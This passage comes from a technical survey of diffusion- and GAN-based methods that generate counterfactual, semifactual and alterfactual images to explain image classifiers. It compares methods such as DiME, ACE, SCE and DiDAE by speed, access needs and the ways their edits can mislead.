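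Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced the first method of this kind, DiME, in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. They preferred diffusion models to GANs because their training is more stable, they cover more of the variety in the data, and their randomness can produce several explanations for one picture. DiME also works with a diffusion model trained without class labels.

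The classifier was trained on clean images, but the image is noisy during the edit, so at each step DiME runs the rest of the denoising and applies the classifier to the resulting clean image. It computes the gradient of a loss that combines the distance from the target class with the perceptual difference from the original. Backpropagating through the whole denoising run would take too much memory, so DiME uses the noising formula as a shortcut and divides the gradient at the clean image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. The result steers one denoising step, and the procedure repeats at the next noise level. If the final image has not changed class, DiME starts again with more weight on the classifier, for up to three attempts in total.

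The repeated inner runs make the method slow. On small pictures of faces, DiME begins at step 60 of 200. Each inner run is one step shorter than the last, so a single attempt takes $60+59+\dots+1$, or roughly 1,800, denoising steps.

### Two ways to make diffusion cheaper

FastDiME, which Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, replaces each inner run with a single calculation. The diffusion model already predicts the noise in the current image. Calling that prediction $\hat\varepsilon$ and solving the noising formula for the clean image gives

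$$\bar x_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The number of denoising steps now grows linearly with the length of the run, rather than quadratically as in DiME. Weng and colleagues report a twentyfold speed-up.

Researchers disagree about the drawbacks of this shortcut. The estimate $\bar x_t$ is an average over all the clean pictures that the noisy one could turn into. Weng and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the average varies less than the single random picture that DiME's gradient depends on at each step. In a two-dimensional toy problem, their method took a straighter path to the target class. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, object that errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. Both may be right, because averaging removes random variation but also gives the classifier a picture unlike those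 it was trained on, especially early in the run, when there is the most noise.

ACE, from the 2023 paper by Jeanneret and colleagues, uses the diffusion model differently. It runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels but puts a filter in front of the classifier. The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to the image and removes it again, in 5 of the model's 50 steps for small faces. With $y'$ as the target class and $L$ as the classification loss, ACE looks for the image $x'$ that minimises

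$$L\big(F_\tau(x');\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x).$$

The filter removes fine-grained noise, so such noise no longer helps to lower the loss. The remaining changes produce a picture that is plausible under the diffusion model. The classifier's weights do not change, so the explanation applies to the original classifier rather than a more robust copy.

Because the filter's denoising redraws the whole picture, an edit that targets a smile may also change the hair. ACE therefore compares the edited image with the original, marks the regions that changed most, and restores everything outside them. Pasting in the old pixels would leave visible seams, so ACE uses RePaint, an existing method for filling in missing parts of a picture, to blend the edited regions with the original image at every denoising step. Using the sum of absolute pixel differences as $d$ gives small, local edits, which are better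 for a smile, while the sum of squares gives broader edits, which are better for age because it affects the whole face.

ACE takes about 500 denoising steps to produce an explanation, and Jeanneret and colleagues found it 3.6 times faster than DiME. But Weng and colleagues point out that the classifier plays no part in ACE's final restoration, so restoring a region could undo the flip. FastDiME instead restores regions during the search. After a warm-up, it compares its estimate of the clean picture with the original at every step and confines further changes to the regions where the two differ.

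### Searching for several distinct reasons

A realistic picture can still be adversarial. A network's output has small local bumps, and some of them lie along the data manifold, among pictures that look natural. A search for the smallest realistic change may stop at one of these bumps, and the edit then reflects a quirk near one picture rather than what the classifier generally responds to. According to Bender and colleagues, DiME, ACE and FastDiME do nothing to prevent this. Their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), is designed to prevent it and to find more than one reason for the same decision.

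1. Train a surrogate classifier $\hat f$ to reproduce the outputs of $f$, on training pictures that include blends of two images and adversarially altered ones. The surrogate also uses smoother internal functions, so its output has fewer bumps.
2. Add noise to the current picture, denoise it with the diffusion model, and apply $\hat f$ to the result. Trace the gradient back through the denoising steps and move the picture so that $\hat f$ falls. Passing through the diffusion model suppresses the parts of the gradient that lead away from realistic pictures.
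3. Block any movement that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same picture.
4. Restore the regions outside the edit with RePaint.
5. Apply the original classifier $f$. If the decision has flipped by a set margin, keep the picture; otherwise return to step 2.
6. Start again from the original picture, with the changes found so far locked.

Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the lock keeps the bow tie in place during the second search, so that search has to remove the hat or change the background. ACE and DiME can produce several edits of one picture only by rerunning with different random noise, and each run may change the same feature. On photographs of faces, SCE found two ways to turn "blond" into "not blond". One darkened the hair, and the other changed features that distinguish men from women. A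 developer who saw only the darker hair would have missed the classifier's reliance on those spurious features.

Restoring regions at every step, rather than only at the end as ACE does, limits the whole search to pictures with few changes. Bender and colleagues care more about how many features change than about the size of the change. When a face is on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest edit that flips the decision can consist of many faint adjustments, but the viewer learns more from one clear change to the mouth.

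Bender and colleagues show that the search depends on the surrogate. On a synthetic dataset, SCE flipped the decision for every picture with the surrogate and for 2 per cent of them without it. Because the real classifier $f$ determines when the search stops, SCE does not accept a picture that changes only the surrogate's decision. But the surrogate $\hat f$ determines the direction of every step. If $f$ is sensitive to something that smoothing removes, SCE will probably not find it, even though that sensitivity may affect real decisions.

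After the searches, SCE groups the edits from the whole dataset by direction and ranks the groups by the average size of the change. For $K$ counterfactuals with $T$ steps each, it needs up to $K\times T$ passes through the diffusion model in each direction. In practice $K$ was 1 or 2, because the search rarely found more than two distinct edits for one picture.

### Editing without a search

The locks and the restored regions work best when features occupy different parts of the picture, as a hat and a bow tie do. Apparent age and sex, however, both affect the whole face. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) present a method called DiDAE (Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders), which separates features by their direction in a representation rather than by their location in the picture. It also replaces the search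 with a single calculation.

DiDAE starts with a foundation model, a large network such as CLIP already trained on a broad collection of images, and keeps its weights frozen. The foundation model turns an image $x$ into a representation $z=\Phi(x)$, and a diffusion model learns to generate images from such representations. DiDAE also needs a dictionary, a list of directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ in the representation space, each ideally standing for one feature. The coefficient $c_k$ is the amount of direction $k$ in a particular image.

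One of the three ways to build the dictionary uses pictures that people have labelled with attributes such as hair colour. A method called orthogonal Procrustes finds perpendicular directions whose coefficients track the labels. DiDAE puts the centred representations in a matrix $Z$ and the labels in a matrix $S$, factorises $Z^{T}S=U\Sigma V^{T}$, and takes the columns of $UV^{T}$ as the directions.

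Without labels, a singular value decomposition of $Z$ gives the directions along which the representations vary most. These may not match anything a person would name. On synthetic pictures of a grey square on a grey background, it recovered the two brightnesses but mixed horizontal and vertical position together.

A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each picture with only a few active directions, also needs no labels. It can have more features than the representation has dimensions. One public sparse autoencoder for CLIP has 6,144 directions. Because these directions are not perpendicular, changing one coefficient does not quite change one feature independently of the others.

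To edit a picture, DiDAE changes one coefficient from $c_k$ to $c_k'$:

$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k .$$

The new value $c_k'$ is the highest or lowest that this coefficient takes in a set of real pictures. To choose between the two, DiDAE fits a linear approximation of the classifier, $P(z)=w^{T}z+b$, and moves in the direction that brings $P$ towards zero. It can also calculate the step that would land exactly on the approximate boundary,

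$$\delta_k^{*}=-\frac{P(z)}{w^{T}v_k} .$$

Suppose that $P(z)=2$ and $w^{T}v_k=0.5$, so that $\delta_k^{*}=-4$. If the picture's coefficient is 1 and the coefficient ranges from −2 to 3 in real pictures, the edit can lower it by at most 3. This lowers $P$ to 0.5, so under the approximation the class stays the same. The feature is relevant, but changing it alone within its normal range does not change this picture's class, so the edit is a semifactual. For large dictionaries, where changing one coefficient is often not enough, DiDAE can lower one coefficient and raise another at the same time.

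The final step turns $z'$ back into an image. The representation leaves out much of the pose, layout and texture, so DiDAE first finds the noise the diffusion model would need to reproduce the original image exactly. It then generates a new image from the same noise, with $z'$ in place of $z$. The noise preserves most of what the representation leaves out, while the new representation changes the chosen feature.

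The invertible network moved along $w$, which combines every feature that the classifier uses. In a face classifier, one such step may change hair colour, make-up and apparent sex together. DiDAE moves along one $v_k$ at a time, so it shows the effect of each feature in a separate image. It also works without access to the classifier's internals, because fitting $P$ requires only the classifier's outputs.

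The gain in speed is large but uneven. On a single A100 graphics processor, Bender and colleagues measured the following rates:

| Counterfactuals per second | Grey squares | Faces | Tissue samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 47.8 | 14.3 | 0.35 |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| DiME, ACE and SCE | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.02–0.03 |

On the squares, DiDAE was about 2,400 times faster than SCE. On the tissue samples, it was 17 times faster than SCE and slightly slower than FastDiME. ACE showed little of its 3.6-fold advantage over DiME in the benchmark. These speeds exclude training the diffusion model and the dictionary, which must be done once for each kind of picture unless someone has already published suitable ones, as they have for everyday photographs.

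DiDAE also gives up part of the original optimisation problem, because it moves a coefficient to the end of its range, not just across the boundary, and so generally doesn't find the smallest change that flips the decision. The larger change is easier to see. Smaller fixed steps, up to the one that sets the coefficient to zero, barely altered the pictures of faces, while very large ones produced unrealistic images. But keeping one coefficient within its usual range does not ensure that its combination with the others is realistic. On ImageNet, many edits that should have changed one feature redrew the entire scene. And if a direction in the dictionary has no clear meaning, the edited picture won't have one either.

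### Three other choices

Mirror-CFE changes the space in which the edit takes place, FiRe changes the amount of noise, and CECAS changes which features the edit may alter.

Chowdhury and colleagues designed Mirror-CFE to work in the classifier's own penultimate layer. It treats the decision boundary as a mirror and moves the activations straight towards their reflection. For two classes, with $f(x)=w^{T}z+b$ as before, the position after a fraction $k$ of the way is

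$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{f(x)}{w^{T}w}\,w ,$$

which makes the logit $(1-2k)f(x)$. The boundary lies at $k=0.5$ and the reflection at $k=1$. This is the invertible network's edit again, but for a classifier that has no inverse. A decoder has to learn to draw the picture for each $z_k$, with extra detail from the classifier's earlier layers. To avoid the invisible noise described above, the training matches distances in pixels to distances in activation space. If the activations at $z_k$ are twice as far from the original as from some picture of the target class, the drawn image should be about twice as far too.

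Mirror-CFE produces a continuous sequence of images, with semifactuals before the decision boundary and counterfactuals after it. Just past the boundary, T-shirts being turned into pullovers had visibly gained sleeves, but the edits from sneaker to ankle boot were still adversarial, and the shoes changed visibly only further along the sequence. For such pairs, viewers learn little from the smallest edit that flips the decision, and a more distant point in the sequence is a better illustration.

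FiRe, by Zeng and colleagues, keeps the noise at one intermediate level (60 per cent picture and 40 per cent noise) and revises the same noisy image up to 15 times. DiME and its successors instead start with a lot of noise, when changes spread across the whole picture, and end with little, when the model can no longer make a substantial change. In FiRe, a separate network predicts the clean picture in one step, with better quality than FastDiME's estimate.

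Two masks, both based on the classifier's gradients, keep the edit local. One covers every region the edit has touched so far, so that a half-finished smile, for example, can continue to develop. The other limits which changes appear in the visible picture. FiRe stops once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. In over 99 per cent of successful cases, this took no more than 10 revisions.

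FiRe produced 1,000 counterfactuals of small faces in 6.37 minutes, about three times faster than *MaskDiME* (2026), which applies similar masks during an ordinary diffusion run and needs no training. FiRe's one-step network took 20.4 hours to train for that dataset on four GPUs. Counting the elapsed training time, FiRe would be faster overall only after nearly 100,000 images.

CECAS, introduced in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has the most questionable design for finding spurious features, because it discourages the edit from changing them. It starts with an attack through a diffusion filter, as in ACE. It also trains another network to split the classifier's internal representation into causal and spurious factors, and penalizes changes to the spurious ones. A second attack, without this penalty, locates the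 pixels that may change, and the method restores the rest.

The resulting pictures can look more sensible. When ACE made young women look old to a classifier, it sometimes added dark patches to their chins, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the correlation between beards and age among men. CECAS avoided the patches, but they could be evidence that the classifier uses beards as a sign of age. If so, removing them hides what a developer needs to know. In support of this possibility, Qiao and colleagues found that fewer decisions flipped as they strengthened the penalty, and they conclude that spurious features had driven many of the earlier flips.

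A developer could learn more by comparing the edits with and without the penalty, though the comparison would depend on how well the method separates causal factors from spurious ones. CECAS assumes that the two are independent of each other, but they typically occur together in training data with a spurious correlation.

### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends first on access to the classifier. DiDAE and SCE can work with the classifier's outputs alone, because each steers the edit with an approximation fitted to those outputs. The other methods need the classifier's gradients or internal activations. The table gives approximate times per edit. The times for DiME, ACE, FastDiME, SCE and DiDAE come from the DiDAE benchmark, and FiRe's comes from a separate test on different hardware.

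| Method | Access to the classifier | Generator | Distinct edits per image | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible network | Full; the classifier must be invertible | The classifier run backwards | One direction, any step size | One forward and one inverse pass |
| DiME | Gradients | Diffusion model | One per run; repeats differ by chance | 33–50 seconds |
| ACE | Gradients | Diffusion model as a filter | One per run; repeats differ by chance | About 33 seconds |
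| FastDiME | Gradients | Diffusion model with a one-step estimate | One per run; repeats differ by chance | 0.4–2.3 seconds |
| SCE | Outputs only; the gradients come from a surrogate | Diffusion model | Usually one or two, kept apart by locks | About 50 seconds, plus training the surrogate |
| Mirror-CFE | Activations, final weights and gradients | Decoder trained for that classifier | One path per target class, any number of steps | One decoder pass, plus training the decoder |
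| CECAS | Gradients and activations | Diffusion model as a filter | One per run | Two attacks and a restoration, plus training the network that separates the factors |
| FiRe | Gradients | One-step network trained for each dataset | One per run | About 0.4 seconds, plus 8.5–20.4 hours of training |
| DiDAE | Outputs only | Diffusion model attached to a frozen foundation model | Up to one per direction in the dictionary | 0.02–3 seconds, plus any training of the generator and dictionary |

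## Making edits that leave the decision unchanged

A search for a counterfactual can stop once the classifier's prediction flips, but a search for an alterfactual has no such signal, because the prediction should stay the same however far the edit goes. The easiest way to keep it the same is to return the original image. In their 2024 study, Mertes and colleagues trained a GAN to avoid this. Its generator takes an image $x$ and returns an edited image $a$. During training, the generator must keep four losses low at once, each of which rules out a different kind of useless edit.

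### The four losses

The first loss is for realism. The GAN's second network, the discriminator, here receives a class $c$ along with each picture, and it estimates the probability $D(a,c)$ that $a$ is a real picture of that class. In the standard form of such a loss, the generator tries to lower

$$L_{\text{real}}=\log\big(1-D(a,c)\big).$$

If the discriminator were not given the class, the generator could turn a boot into a realistic sneaker and add a faint pattern that keeps the classifier's answer at "ankle boot". With the class, the discriminator would reject the sneaker because it isn't an ankle boot.

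The second loss keeps the classifier's answer the same. It is the cross-entropy between the class to be kept and the classifier's probabilities for the edited image:

$$L_{\text{class}}=-\sum_k y_k\log p_k(a),$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. If the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. The equation printed in the paper has no minus sign. Minimising it as printed would reward the generator for making the original class *less* likely, which would produce counterfactuals. The results below show that the generator did the opposite, so this is almost certainly a misprint.

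The third loss makes the edit large. It is the structural similarity (SSIM) of the two images, a standard measure that compares them window by window. If $\mu$ is the mean brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xa}$ the covariance of the two images, then

$$\text{SSIM}(x,a)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_a+c_1)(2\sigma_{xa}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_a^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_a^2+c_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. A plain patch that goes from nearly black (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) to nearly white (0.9) scores about 0.22, and a patch whose light and dark stripes trade places can score below zero. This loss prevents the generator from simply copying the original, which would satisfy the other three.

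The fourth loss is the change in the distance to the decision boundary, for which the support vector machine described earlier stands in. If $s$ is the signed distance to the machine's boundary, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SVM}}=\big|\,s(\phi(x))-s(\phi(a))\,\big| .$$

Without it, the edit could remove most of the boot's margin but keep the class, which would make it a semifactual. Cross-entropy with a fixed target keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, so by itself it would also reward the generator for turning a doubtful boot into an obvious one, perhaps by raising the shaft. The fourth loss penalises both changes. A developer who has the weights of a two-class network could get the same effect without the stand-in by penalising the change in the logit difference, $|f(x)-f(a)|$.

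By definition, an alterfactual must keep the same class and the same distance from the decision boundary as the original image. The GAN is only penalized for changing them, and training balances those penalties against a reward for a large change to the image, so some of its edits will not meet the definition.

### Boots, digits and masked faces

Mertes and colleagues tried the system on a classifier that tells ankle boots from sneakers with 96.7 per cent accuracy. They also used the system to produce counterfactuals, which are meant to stay similar to the original picture but be classified as the other class.

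| Edit | Intended effect on the class | How often it succeeded | Average SSIM with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alterfactual | Stays the same | 96.20% | 0.32 |
| Counterfactual | Flips | 87.70% | 0.90 |

The alterfactuals changed the shoes far more than the counterfactuals did, and only about one in 26 changed the predicted class. That is a good result for the generator, but it is weaker evidence about the classifier than it may appear. If each boot were replaced with a random other boot that the classifier also gets right, the class would never change, and the two pictures would probably have low structural similarity too. That wouldn't show that every difference between the two boots is irrelevant. An alterfactual differs from a random other boot in its distance to the decision boundary, which neither figure measures.

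The same problem is more serious in two further runs, on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and on pictures of masked faces, because Mertes and colleagues dropped the boundary-distance loss. Without it, a "4" whose open top has almost closed, so that the classifier comes close to labelling it a "9", would count as a success as long as the label was still "4". The two runs show that the generator can edit other kinds of picture without changing the classifier's decision, but not that the features it changed are irrelevant, since nothing in the training distinguished alterfactuals from semifactuals.

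No later alterfactual generator for images appears to exist. The method Nguyen and colleagues published a few months afterwards is for text. But the parts for a diffusion-based image version exist. DiDAE edits a picture along one direction $v_k$ at a time. If $v_k$ is at right angles to the weights of DiDAE's linear approximation of the classifier, a step of any size along $v_k$ leaves the approximation's output unchanged, so a long step would be a candidate alterfactual. A developer would still have to run the real classifier on the finished picture, because both the linear approximation and the redrawing introduce errors.

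### Stopping short of the boundary

Semifactuals also leave the class unchanged, but they change features that matter. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) introduced PIECE, which edits an image towards another class and stops before the classification changes. It needs a GAN trained on the same data as the classifier.

PIECE first picks the other class. If the classifier got the picture wrong, PIECE uses the correct label. If the classifier got it right, PIECE moves the picture away from its current class and uses the first class the picture enters. It then looks for activations in the penultimate layer that would be unusual in that other class. It models activation $i$ with the probability $\theta_i$ that the activation is above zero and a distribution $f_i$ of its values when it is. It estimates both from the training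 pictures that the classifier assigns to the other class, whatever their labels, because the aim is to describe what the network has learned.

Suppose the picture is a "9" and the other class is "4". One activation is zero for this "9" but above zero in 97 per cent of the pictures that the network classifies as "4". A zero there has a probability of only 3 per cent for a "4", which is below PIECE's threshold of 5 per cent, so the activation counts as exceptional. If it has a positive weight for the class "4", PIECE raises it to its expected value under $f_i$. PIECE corrects only the exceptional activations whose correction would favour the other class, starting with the least probable. To make a semifactual, it stops while the classification is still "9". Gradient descent then finds the GAN picture whose activations are closest to the altered ones. In the published example, the loop of the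 "9" has opened so far that the digit looks rather like a "4", but the network still classifies it as a "9".

This is nearly the reverse of an alterfactual. Each correction PIECE makes is meant to bring the picture closer to the boundary, so the developer learns that the loop matters and how much of it can be removed without changing the classification. The picture gives no information about features that don't affect the classification.

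Researchers disagree about how large such an edit should be. Kenny and Keane see an advantage in semifactuals needing fewer changes than counterfactuals, because fewer changes are easier to interpret. Alfano and colleagues hold that a larger difference makes a semifactual more convincing. Both can be right if the edit changes few features but changes each a lot.

Kenny and Keane recommend semifactuals partly because they can persuade people that a classifier is correct. That is a doubtful benefit, because PIECE can produce semifactuals for wrong answers as well as right ones. The open-looped "9" may show that the classifier is highly confident, but if the loop has opened so far that most people would now call the digit a "4", the classifier's unchanged answer is a mistake.

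### Searching the set of equivalent images

An alterfactual is one image from an enormous set that the classifier treats alike. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls such a set a pre-image, which contains all the inputs that produce the same activations in a given layer, the same logits, or the same class. Several methods explore these sets without first choosing a feature to edit.

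Metamers belong to the pre-image of a layer. Feather and colleagues generated them for ten image classifiers, starting from random noise so as not to favour any kind of object. They accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original photograph and its activations matched the photograph's much more closely, by three separate measures, than the activations of two random training pictures match each other. People's wrong answers on metamers from the last layers had no reliable pattern, so these images did not systematically suggest some other object.

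Feather and colleagues also found that people recognised a network's metamers more often when *other* networks recognised them. This suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network and not required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* builds on this by fitting one image to about four networks in turn. Other networks then assigned late-layer metamers to the original class about 42 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent in most previous experiments. The gain was clear for convolutional networks but much smaller for transformers, and these results measure recognition by networks, not people. The more widely recognised images are less useful for explaining one particular classifier, because fitting several networks removes the peculiarities a developer is looking for.

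Level set traversal holds a single number nearly constant, the probability of one class, and heads for a picture of something else. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* gives the procedure. Let $x$ be the current image, $x_t$ the target picture and $g$ the gradient of the classification loss for the original class. The direct route to the target is $x_t-x$. The method removes the part of it that lies along $g$ and takes a step along what remains:

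$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\left[(x_t-x)-\frac{(x_t-x)\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g\right].$$

A small enough step at right angles to the gradient leaves the probability almost unchanged. Because the network is not linear, the method also adds a small correction that raises the probability, and it stops if the probability has fallen too far below its starting value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and keeping the step at right angles to the gradient rules out only one of 150,528 independent directions, so the edit can nearly always move closer to the target.

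In the paper's example, a photograph of a goose turns step by step into a Scottish terrier while a standard network stays highly confident that it is a goose. Across about 1,000 starting pictures with five targets each, the final images had an average structural similarity of 0.990 with their targets.

That figure also shows the demonstration's weakness. On average, the largest change to any one value in the target photograph was 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 12 levels out of 255. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can be an example of either failure, depending on the picture it is compared with. Here the result is an adversarial change if compared with the terrier and an invariance if compared with the goose. The network does respond to terriers, because it would normally recognise the untouched photograph. If it does recognise it, the decision boundary is at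 least as close to the final image as that photograph is, which is a very short distance. An edit can therefore preserve the class and confidence but leave the image very close to the boundary in pixel space.

The paper's answer is that the images between the start and the end matter too. Along the straight line from the starting image to the final one, the probability of the original class averaged 0.96, down from 0.99 at the start. For an ordinary adversarial image, the line to a real image of the class it imitates passes through a region where the probability of that class is close to zero. The region classified as goose therefore does extend a long way towards the terrier. But the intermediate images are blends of two photographs, which a classifier would rarely be given in use.

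### What people saw when the search went further

The third method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, is the search by Tausani and colleagues described earlier. It is the closest of these to an alterfactual search because it maximises the change. An image generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary algorithm produces 50 codes per round, for up to 500 rounds. The algorithm ranks the pictures on two scores: how far each one is from the original in the chosen layer, and how closely it preserves the activation of one output unit. A picture outranks another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, so the user doesn't have to set a trade-off between them in advance. The best codes then shape the next round. One search takes about two minutes and needs neither gradients nor access to the network's weights.

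Swapping the two aims gives an adversarial search, so the two kinds of edit can be compared directly. On a network trained to resist adversarial changes, silencing the output unit required changing the image by an average pixel distance of 72. The invariant images were an average distance of 271 from the originals, which is more than the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs.

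To test whether people could still recognise such images, the researchers applied the method to natural photographs from 12 categories and showed the results to 25 people. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and the participant then chose one of the 12 categories. People recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's at every depth, but depth had opposite effects on the two. The robust network's images were easiest to recognise when the search had maximised the change in pixels and became harder in deeper layers, whereas the standard network's were easiest when the search had maximised the change in a late layer. Because exposure was so brief, an image that people failed to recognise isn't necessarily meaningless, but the comparison between the networks is fair because both sets of images were shown equally briefly.

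Robust training may make a network's images easier for people to recognise, as these results seem to show, but it doesn't automatically make the network's unchanged decisions more trustworthy. Feather and colleagues likewise found that changes to training made metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural pictures. But robust training can also make a classifier ignore more changes. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* measured a network's average confidence in the original class over all blends of a starting picture with two of the final images. It was 0.83 for a robust network and 0.56 for a standard one, even though the robust network was less confident about the starting pictures. The paper also recounts an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues on a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87 per cent of test digits, no change below a certain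 size could alter its answer. Changes within that size were enough to turn some digits into others, but the classifier kept its original answers, as guaranteed, and its agreement with people fell to 60 per cent.

Noise and near-copies of other photographs make poor explanations, so Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained a GAN to generate natural-looking pictures from only a classifier's logits and some random numbers. Changing the random numbers while keeping the logits fixed alters the picture in ways that the logits apparently do not encode. These were mostly small changes in shape, pose, size and position. The GAN often flipped pictures left to right but never top to bottom, probably because training had included mirrored and shifted copies of the pictures. Colour, texture and background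 mostly stayed the same, so the logits contain a good deal of information about them.

These variations are easy to describe in words, as an explanation should be. But when Teterwak and colleagues gave the reconstructions back to the classifiers, those made from correctly classified pictures kept their class only 54 per cent of the time with a robust network and 49.3 per cent with a standard one. That is far above chance with a thousand classes, but about half of the supposed invariances still changed the decision. The classifier may not produce the same logits for a generated picture as the ones the generator was given. Anyone who generates an edit meant to leave the decision unchanged therefore has to run it through the classifier again before interpreting it.

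### When an unchanged decision is bad news

If an edit turns an ankle boot into a sneaker and the classifier still labels the image "ankle boot", the classifier has a fault. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance, meaning that the classifier's output stays the same when an edit changes the correct label.

They demonstrated it with an invertible network, built so that its final layer divides into two parts. One part, $z_s$, consists of the logits. The other, $z_n$, contains everything else about the picture, and the classifier makes no use of it. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, that would leave 149,528 numbers in $z_n$. Jacobsen and colleagues took the logits from one picture and the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards:

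$$x_{\text{new}}=F^{-1}\big(z_s^{(1)},\,z_n^{(2)}\big).$$

The new image looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. The network classified about as accurately as common ones, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5 per cent, compared with 28.7 for VGG19 and 30.4 for ResNet-18. A gradient search produced the same kind of image for an ordinary ResNet-152, which is not invertible, with logits that matched approximately.

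These networks classify most ordinary photographs correctly, so the experiment does not show that they ignore the objects in their pictures. In real photographs, the logits and the remaining numbers vary together, so the logits are a good guide to the rest of the image. This also explains why Teterwak and colleagues could recover so much detail from logits that, according to Jacobsen and colleagues, contain only a small fraction of what people perceive. The experiment combined the logits and the remaining numbers in ways that real photographs probably never do. When a search is not limited to natural images, almost any content can accompany any logits. The size of the set that a classifier "treats alike" therefore depends heavily on which images the search can include.

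A synthetic test avoids some of this difficulty because the correct label has an exact definition. Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, but they could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first one discarded, did not fail in this way, which showed that those numbers contained information the first network had learned to do without.

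They blame the usual training objective. Because an invertible network loses nothing, the information that a picture $x$ carries about its label $y$ is a fixed amount that divides into two parts:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Cross-entropy training increases the first part, but once a few features predict the label well on the training pictures, it does little to make the network use the others. Jacobsen and colleagues propose training a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, and training the network to make that classifier fail, which forces information about the label into the logits. They prove that the logits then retain all of this information under certain changes in the data. This is risky for a developer worried about spurious features. If a copyright tag also carries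 information about the label "horse" in the training pictures, this objective would push the tag into the logits along with the horse.

An edit therefore needs two judgements: what the classifier now answers, and what the correct answer now is.

| | The correct label stays the same | The correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier's answer stays the same** | The edit may have changed only irrelevant features | The classifier has ignored a core feature |
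| **The classifier's answer changes** | The classifier relies on a spurious feature, or the change is adversarial | The classifier has probably used a core feature |

The alterfactual GAN is poorly suited to finding cases in the upper right cell. Suppose a classifier ignores the shaft and recognises ankle boots by their heels. Removing the shaft would then change the picture a lot without moving it towards the decision boundary. But the discriminator would penalise the result for looking like a sneaker instead of an ankle boot. The loss that keeps the edits sensible therefore also discourages edits that would reveal the classifier's worst omissions. To find a neglected core feature, a developer has to edit that feature deliberately, for example by removing the shaft from many boots, and count how often the classifier still predicts "ankle boot".

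## Checking that an edit reflects the classifier

When an edit changes a classifier's answer from "ankle boot" to "sneaker", the developer doesn't know which change in the image caused it. The edit may have removed the boot's shaft, altered its stitching and added a pattern too faint to see, and any of these could have changed the answer. Edits commonly mislead in five ways.

| Problem | Symptom | Test |
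|---|---|---|
| Adversarial change | The decision flips, but a person sees no difference or only a meaningless texture | Run the edit through a separately trained copy of the classifier, and show it to a person |
| Several features changed at once | Hair, make-up and apparent sex all change together | Make each change alone, then in combination |
| Correlations the generator learned | The picture contains changes that nothing in the classifier explains | Repeat the edit for a classifier with random weights |
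| A minor feature in place of the dominant one | The edit is small and sensible, but the same change has little effect on other pictures | Edit each candidate feature in many pictures and compare the effects |
| One route to the flip hides others | Every rerun changes the same feature | Lock that feature and search again |

### Where misleading edits come from

An adversarial change exploits a quirk of one network. A second network trained from different starting weights to give the same answers will usually have different quirks, so an edit that flips the original network's decision but not the copy's is probably adversarial. In their 2026 study of DiDAE, Bender and colleagues picked sixteen faces at random and showed every method's attempts on each one. DiME and ACE flipped most of the decisions through faint, low-contrast changes.

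If an edit changes several features, the developer can make each change separately. *Explaining in Diffusion* does this for faces, birds and diseased plants, and reports the classifier's score for single attributes and for combinations. The scores are useful as well as the decisions, because changing one feature may not flip the decision even if the classifier uses that feature. Bender and colleagues found this with a classifier trained on faces in which blond hair was almost perfectly correlated with sex. When an edit changed only the hair, the person's sex was still evidence for the original class, and the decision flipped only about half the time.

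The generator is another source of error, because it learns which features occur together in its training pictures. If most sneakers in those pictures are white, it may turn a black boot into a white sneaker even though the classifier does not use colour. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that with a text prompt, the model relies on such correlations, so even a minor edit can cause spurious changes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes a related fault in guidance, a technique that makes a diffusion model's output match its instructions more closely. The usual form strengthens all attributes equally, including those meant to stay unchanged.

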